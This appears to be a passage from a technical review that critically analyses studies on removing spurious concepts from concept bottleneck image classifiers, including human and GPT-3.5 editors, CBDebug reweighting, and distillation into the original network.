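
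Researchers usually judge Waterbirds edits by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. Sammani and colleagues report only overall accuracy. An edit that made the models answer "landbird" more often could raise accuracy on landbirds while lowering it on waterbirds, and overall accuracy would hide most of that change.

Even with lower weights on the background concepts, no model reached 60%. Removing a misleading concept helps only to the extent that the remaining concepts can separate the classes, and the bird concepts in this list evidently don't do that well.

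Another of their experiments bears on how much a deletion removes. They took ten ImageNet classes, had a language model write five concepts for each, and built bottlenecks from the 50 concepts. For every image, they then set the scores of the five concepts belonging to its true class to zero. Accuracy fell by about 20 points (from 96.8% to 76.0% with a ResNet-50). They present the drop as proof that these concepts matter. But the model still identified three-quarters of the images correctly using only concepts written for the other nine classes, when guessing would give 10%. If those five concepts had been a shortcut that someone wanted to remove, the model would have kept most of its ability to use it.

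### Shortcuts without a name in the list

All the deletions above depend on the unwanted feature having its own entry in the concept list. A general bank of visual concepts is likely to cover MetaShift's dogs, cats and books because they are everyday objects. In another experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues classified skin lesions with eight concepts, including blue-whitish veils and pigment networks. Suppose the malignant lesions in such a dataset were photographed next to a ruler more often than benign ones. None of the clinical concepts describes a ruler, so even an editor who knew about the problem would have no weight to set to zero. The ruler could still affect the prediction by raising or lowering the clinical scores.

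A long concept list is more likely to include the spurious concept. In one of Sammani and colleagues' examples, the top concept for a picture of a dumbbell was "lift arm on the side", which reflects the known bias that most training photographs of dumbbells show somebody lifting one. The bottleneck of Schrodi and colleagues finds directions first and names them later, so it can pick up a shortcut that nobody thought to list, provided that the person naming the directions recognises it from the top images.

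The editor also has to know that the concept is spurious where the model will be used. Dogs have nothing to do with what makes something a table, so deleting "dog" is safe nearly anywhere. But deleting "water" would make a model less accurate at sorting photographs from a nature reserve where most waterbirds are on water. The Waterbirds test set is built so that backgrounds carry no information about the class, which makes deletion the right choice there.

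A concept that looks absurd may not be worth deleting either. When Sammani and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words as concepts, the drake, a duck, became associated with "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the sentence encoder connected its name with the musician Drake. They report that such mistaken associations supply about 0.01% of the total logit, so removing them would hardly ever change a prediction.

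## Concept removal by people and retraining after removal

In the tests with dogs and tables, the editor knew which concept was misleading because the experimenters had planted it. Someone with a real model usually has only a list of concepts and a suspicion that something is wrong, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, chose which concepts to remove.

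### Thirty people and ten concepts

The experiment used nine MetaShift scenarios, each with five classes, one of which (the shifted class) appeared in misleading surroundings during training. The models used CLIP's image encoder as the backbone and took their concept vectors from its text encoder, so they were built without concept labels. In each scenario, participants saw the five classes, which one was shifted, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. They ticked the concepts to remove, and the software set those concepts' weights for the shifted class to zero without renormalising the rest. Participants saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

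On average, participants removed 3.65 of the ten concepts and took 34.3 seconds per scenario. The table gives accuracy on the shifted class.

| Model | Unedited | Random removal | People's removal | Greedy removal | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual path | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| With residual path | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Random removal is a good control because it deletes the same number of concepts from the same ten. It lowered accuracy slightly, so the 9.9-point gain must depend on which concepts people chose. Greedy removal also deletes the same number, but it removes them one at a time, using knowledge of the test setting to pick the concept whose removal helps most. Without that knowledge, people achieved over 80% of the gain from greedy removal.

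All 30 participants raised the average over the nine scenarios, and 26 improved at least six scenarios, but only 8 improved all nine. The results for individual scenarios without the residual path may explain why so few did.

| Class and training surroundings | Shifted class, unedited | People's removal | Greedy removal | All five classes, unedited | People's removal | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
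| Bed, dogs | 72.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Keyboard, cats | 52.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| Bed, cats | 70.0% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 66.8% |
| Couch, cats | 68.0% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 82.8% | 84.1% | 89.2% |
| Painting, lamps | 58.0% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Pillow, clocks | 74.0% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 84.8% |
| Television, fireplaces | 42.0% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
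| Fork, tomatoes | 60.0% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Car, snow | 62.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 73.2% |

Keyboards alone account for 30% of the total gain. For paintings, the average gain is little more than one image in 50, so a participant could easily miss it. The clearest failure is couches, where greedy removal gained 20 points and people gained only 7 from the same ten concepts.

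People may have beaten random removal because, as with the dog-and-table edit, deleting a positive weight helps a class only on images where the concept's score is negative. A keyboard photographed without a cat might well have a negative score for "fur" and a positive one for "keys", so deleting "fur" would help and deleting "keys" would hurt. If every score were positive, as with the raw CLIP similarities quoted earlier, no such deletion could raise accuracy on the shifted class. The benefit therefore depends on how the scores are centred, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't discuss.

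### Did people find the spurious concept?

The paper doesn't report how often participants removed the concept behind the shift, and they may not have been shown that concept. ConceptNet supplied concepts linked to the five class names, which were beach, bus, airplane, keyboard and bird in the case of keyboards with cats. "Cat" would be in the list only if ConceptNet linked it to one of those names. Otherwise, the model could have detected the cats through a concept such as "animal", which is related to "bird".

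A participant who sees "animal" among the top concepts for "keyboard" can delete it without guessing that the training photographs contained cats. The instructions encouraged this by suggesting that participants might remove concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class. The study is good evidence that people can spot concepts that don't belong to a familiar object, but weaker evidence that they can diagnose what went wrong in training, which they may not need to do.

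Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the original work in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They confirmed that post-hoc bottlenecks preserve accuracy and don't need labelled concept datasets, but did not confirm that the models allow global editing. Although this finding concerns editing in general and not the user study in particular, it is a reason to treat the 9.9 points as one group's result.

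### What happened to the other four classes

Accuracy on the shifted class does not count images of other classes that an edit causes the model to misclassify, but the appendix reports accuracy across all five classes. When people removed concepts from models without the residual path, overall accuracy rose in all nine scenarios, and the average rose from 80.3% to 82.2%.

With equal numbers of test images per class, a 9.9-point gain on one class in five would raise overall accuracy by about 2 points if accuracy on the other four stayed the same. Overall accuracy rose by 1.9 points, so the other four classes lost about 0.1 point on average, which is negligible. This addresses the concern about side effects for pruning, but not for pruning with renormalisation.

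Fine-tuning looks much worse by the same calculation. It raised accuracy on the shifted class by 20 points but lowered it by 5 to 6 points on the others, and its overall accuracy averaged 79.9%, slightly below the unedited model's. For beds photographed with cats, it cut overall accuracy from 80.4% to 66.8%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call fine-tuning an oracle and say that people achieved about half its gain, but people did better than fine-tuning over all five classes.

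### Why the residual path did little harm here

In the user study, people's removals gained 9.4 points with the residual path, nearly as much as without it. When the experimenters removed a known concept, the residual had cut the gain from 9.3 points to 5.8. Those earlier figures include renormalisation, which nobody applied in the user study, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. With pruning alone, the residual made little difference to the known-concept results either, with gains across the ten scenarios averaging 1.9 points without it and 1.7 with it.

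The residual may also have mattered less in the user study. Adding it changed the unedited models' accuracy on the shifted class by at most 6 points, and had no effect for beds with dogs, beds with cats and keyboards with cats. In the known-concept experiment, it lowered accuracy on keyboards by 22 points. A plausible reason is that concepts from CLIP's text encoder capture more of what the backbone encodes. On CIFAR-100, the residual raised accuracy by 16 points in a model with 170 labelled concepts and by 9 points in one with CLIP concepts.

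But the experiments also differ in their backbones, scenarios and number of concepts removed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Researchers could find out by applying the same removals to both kinds of concept bank on one backbone. Reporting the size of the residual's contribution to each logit would also help, since a residual that contributes almost nothing can't preserve much of a deleted concept.

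### Turning removed concepts into image weights

After a concept is deleted, the scores of overlapping concepts can still contain traces of it, and a model that relied heavily on it may have little other information to predict from. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) addresses both problems by retraining the model after the removal. Its method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to weight each training image.

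An editor marks concepts as spurious for the whole task, and the software sets their weights to zero in every class. It then collects those concepts' scores on all the training images. If the editor removed "beach" and "forest", each image has two scores that stand in for a hand-made label of its background.

The reweighting step, called permutation weighting, starts by pairing each image's removed-concept scores v with its class y. A second copy of the data has the classes shuffled, which breaks any link between background and bird. A classifier then learns to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If η is the probability it gives to "shuffled", the image's weight is

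u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird with a high "forest" score is rare in the real data but more common in the shuffled data. If η is 0.8 for such an image, its weight is 4. A waterbird with a high "beach" score might have an η of 0.3 and a weight of 0.43. To stabilize the weights, the researchers average them over five shuffles and score each image with a classifier that didn't train on it.

They report the average weights for one randomly chosen editor on the usual version of Waterbirds, in which about 5% of the training birds appear against the wrong background. The last column gives the weight, calculated from the group sizes, needed to make background and class completely unrelated.

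| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight for full balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights reduce the difference in backgrounds between waterbirds and landbirds by about half. Before weighting, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds are on water. Afterwards, those shares are about 61% and 12%, so water still predicts "waterbird", probably because the concept scores are imperfect substitutes for the true background. Bad scores do less damage here than when they are used to correct a single image, because they only have to be informative on average to shift the weights.

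The augmentation step works on images with low weights, which mostly show the familiar pairing of bird and background. The chance of altering an image is

p = ((u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights, and γ is 2 in most of the experiments. The software blends a chosen image with a picture of one of the removed concepts, using 75% of the original and 25% of the concept picture, and leaves the class label alone. A waterbird on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo. Finally, the final layer trains again on the weighted and altered images. The backbone and the concept vectors of a post-hoc bottleneck stay frozen.

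Because the vectors don't change, "orange wings" may respond to water as much after retraining as before. But once water predicts the class less well, putting weight on a concept that responds to it is less useful in training. CBDebug therefore doesn't need to remove the overlap between concepts, but unlike simple pruning, it needs the training images and their class labels.

### Accuracy on the worst group

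Six computer science graduate students removed concepts for Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift. In this version of MetaShift, the model tells cats from dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Enouen and Galhotra also repeated the removals with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, and added two datasets, CelebA and ISIC. In CelebA, the task is to tell blonde hair from dark hair, and the misleading cue is gender. ISIC contains skin-lesion images with seven misleading cues, including rulers and ink markings.

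The table gives worst-group accuracy for post-hoc bottlenecks, except on ISIC, where the measure is AUROC. "Retraining" means removing the concepts and refitting the final layer on the original data.

| Data | Editor | Unedited | Removal | Retraining | Reweighting only | Augmentation only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | People | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 51.9% |
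| Waterbirds | GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 61.9% | 32.9% | 58.3% |
| MetaShift | People | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| MetaShift | GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 53.3% | 38.9% | 51.3% |
| ISIC (AUROC) | GPT-3.5 | 0.393 | 0.417 | 0.377 | 0.526 | 0.186 | 0.580 |

Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy in every row where it was measured, the opposite of the result in the 30-person study. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that their post-hoc models used only 10 to 30 concepts and relied on the shortcut instead of better ones, so deletion left them with too little useful information. The balance between the classes probably matters too, because deleting several large weights without adjusting the constant terms can push most images into one of the two classes. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2%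 to 19.9%, far below chance, as one would expect if the model assigned most faces to the rarer class. Refitting only the constant terms would show how much of the loss comes from this imbalance, but Enouen and Galhotra didn't try it.

Ordinary retraining repairs some of the damage but also introduces new shortcuts. In one Waterbirds model, the five main concepts for "landbird" originally included "forest" and "tree". After an editor's removals and ordinary retraining, "bamboo" replaced them. Editors see only the concepts that the model currently uses, but retraining can draw on the whole concept bank, so it can add a background concept that no editor has reviewed. With CBDebug, the five main concepts for "landbird" were all descriptions of birds, such as "olive crown" and "hawk-like body".

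Even with those names, the scores may not mean what they appear to. After CBDebug on MetaShift, the top concepts for "cat" included both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers", and those for "dog" included both "long snout" and "short snout". The scores may respond to whiskers and snouts regardless of length. An editor reading the list would have no reason to remove any of these concepts, and the classifier may work well, but correcting "short" to "long" would make little sense.

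The gains from CBDebug are large compared with the differences between sessions. On Waterbirds, people's sessions had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so the standard error of their average is about 6.6 points, while the gain was 26.1 points. The final worst-group accuracy is less impressive, because random guessing would get about half of that group right. The AUROC of 0.580 on ISIC is also only a little better than chance. MetaShift is the only dataset here with good final accuracy on the worst group.

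Reweighting accounts for most of the improvement, and adding augmentation sometimes reduces it. On Waterbirds, when people chose the concepts to remove, reweighting alone gave an average accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 73.6% for the full method, and accuracy on the worst group was also slightly higher. Augmentation helped on MetaShift and ISIC. Choosing between the versions requires validation images with known groups, which most people who would use the method don't have.

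### Six editors and a language model

Enouen and Galhotra had two students edit each trained model. Their average agreement was 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, but the paper doesn't give the formula for agreement. If it is the share of concepts on which both students made the same keep-or-remove decision, two people deciding by coin toss would agree 50% of the time on average. If it is the overlap between the two sets of removed concepts, 51.4% is less concerning. The same students agreed much more when they judged PIP-Net, a bottleneck whose concepts are image patches rather than words, at 97.9% and 82.4%. However, PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts, and if editors keep most of a long list, their keep-or-remove agreement will be high even when they remove different concepts.

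Despite the disagreement, CBDebug's results on MetaShift varied by only 1.3 points between sessions, possibly because the concepts overlap. If one editor removes "bookcase" and another removes "bedroom", the reweighting step can use either concept's score to help identify images of indoor scenes. Editors may not need to choose the same concepts as long as each removes some that relate to the background. The paper has no control that retrains with randomly chosen concepts, which would test how much the editors' choices matter. Results on Waterbirds varied widely between sessions, but they don't separate the effect of the editor from that of the training run.

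GPT-3.5 received only the task, a definition of "spurious" and one concept at a time, without images or weights. It removed more concepts than the students did. After CBDebug, worst-group accuracy with GPT-3.5's removals was 6.4 points higher than with the students' on Waterbirds and 1.8 points lower on MetaShift. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

A human editor may still be necessary, because the prompt nearly contained the answer. It defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through dataset bias. That rule is right for benchmarks built around misleading backgrounds, but it would also delete "water" from a model meant for the nature reserve, where water is useful evidence. An editor who knows where the model will be used could keep that concept.

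Some methods don't use human feedback. Learning from Failure uses the course of training to infer which images contradict a shortcut, and gives them more weight. With PIP-Net, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 75.4%, compared with 79.4% for CBDebug with the students' removals. On MetaShift, Learning from Failure reached 56.0% and CBDebug reached 57.3%. The feedback seems to have helped, at least on Waterbirds, but the two methods also use different algorithms, which could explain some of the difference.

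### What the editors already knew

Both groups of human editors had more help than a typical user would. The 30 volunteers knew which class needed attention and were asked to remove concepts that might hinder generalisation. The students read an example about a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and learned that the experimenters had added potentially spurious concepts to the concept bank. No one in either study edited a model that needed no correction. The results therefore don't show how often people would remove concepts from such a model unnecessarily, though the loss from random removal suggests that doing so would reduce performance.

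The studies also used familiar objects. Almost anyone can decide whether a harbour is part of a bird, but it takes a dermatologist to judge whether "irregular streaks" are a legitimate sign of melanoma or a quirk of one hospital's photographs. Even a dermatologist may have good medical reasons to keep a concept whose score actually responds to ink markings. These studies tested neither clinicians nor ornithologists, and the ISIC edits came from GPT-3.5. A more realistic test would give experts a model with an unknown number of faults, possibly none, and let them see the images as well as the words. It would then measure accuracy in the setting where the experts intend to use the model.

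### Distilling the edited bottleneck into the original network

All these edits change the bottleneck and leave the backbone unchanged. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to transfer an edit back to the original network, and choose the concepts without a human editor.

They first find the classes that the network most often confuses on validation images, such as sweet peas and bougainvillea. For these classes, they build a small bottleneck that imitates the network. A separate tool extracts image patches that matter to the network, and CLIP scores the patches against phrases written by ChatGPT. A linear layer then learns to reproduce the network's outputs from these scores.

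The selection rule multiplies each concept's score by its weight and by the gradient of the class output. In a linear layer, that gradient is the score itself, so the contribution of concept j to class k on one image comes to

sⱼ² × w(k,j)

For each confused class, the method sums these contributions over two sets of images. It first ranks concepts by their most negative totals over images that truly belong to the class, since these concepts count against the right answer. It then ranks concepts by their most positive totals over images that the bottleneck wrongly assigns to the class. Finally, it zeroes the weights of the top concepts on both lists.

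The second total includes only the errors a concept causes, not the correct predictions it supports. Suppose "pink petals" makes the model misclassify 5 other flowers as "bougainvillea" but helps it recognise 60 real bougainvilleas. Only the 5 mistakes count towards its removal. A rule that compared the two effects, or measured validation accuracy after each deletion, would be less likely to remove useful evidence.

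To transfer the edit to the original network, Xiong and colleagues train it for ten more epochs on the validation images. The training targets are the edited bottleneck's probabilities for the confused classes and the network's own earlier probabilities for all the others. This process, called distillation, changes the network's weights, so the resulting classifier no longer needs the bottleneck.

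Accuracy rose for all six architectures in the main results, by about 1 point on average. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for a ResNet variant on CIFAR-10. For two of the architectures, the researchers also removed random concepts and distilled the result in the same way.

| Network | Dataset | Original | Random removal | Chosen removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50 | Flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
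| NFResNet50 | CUB | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50 | Aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small | Flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small | CUB | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small | Aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Random removal beat the original network every time, although the researchers say it performs poorly. Its average gain was 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for the chosen concepts, so about 40% of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the right concepts. The extra training may account for that part. Distilling the bottleneck with no concepts removed would have measured the effect of the extra training directly. The researchers also picked the number of removals that worked best in several trials, which favours the chosen concepts if they used the test images to decide.

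Other figures suggest that something besides the edit affected the network. Across three networks tested on flowers, distillation corrected 144 errors, 52 of which were unrelated to the edited classes. ViT-Small's accuracy also rose from 97.24% to 98.20% after distillation from an edited bottleneck that was only 80.28% accurate on flowers, up 0.18 points from before the edit.

*Intervening in Black Box* offers some direct evidence that the network changed what it relied on. In one example, the network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the method removed the phrase "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". After distillation, the importance of the matching image feature fell from 0.11 to 0.05 and the prediction became correct. But such examples come only from images that distillation had corrected, and the paper doesn't show how removing phrases at random affects the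 same features. Some of the removed phrases also fit the pictures badly. One phrase removed for a shiny cowbird mistaken for an American crow was "black webbed foot", but neither bird has webbed feet.

Thirty paid volunteers without specialist knowledge rated the removed concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1, as cues for the true class, cues for the wrong class, and related cues shared by both. All three average ratings were above 0.5. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the method targets exactly the cues that mislead both people and networks. The ratings can't support that conclusion because the volunteers didn't rate any concepts that the method had kept. Also, a classifier should normally use cues for the true class.

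Xiong and colleagues tested only on standard test sets, where a network can gain a point of accuracy while still using the same shortcuts. An experiment on Waterbirds could show whether a network stops using a concept after this treatment. It would remove the background concepts from the bottleneck, distil the bottleneck into a network trained on the biased photographs, and measure that network's accuracy on waterbirds on land.
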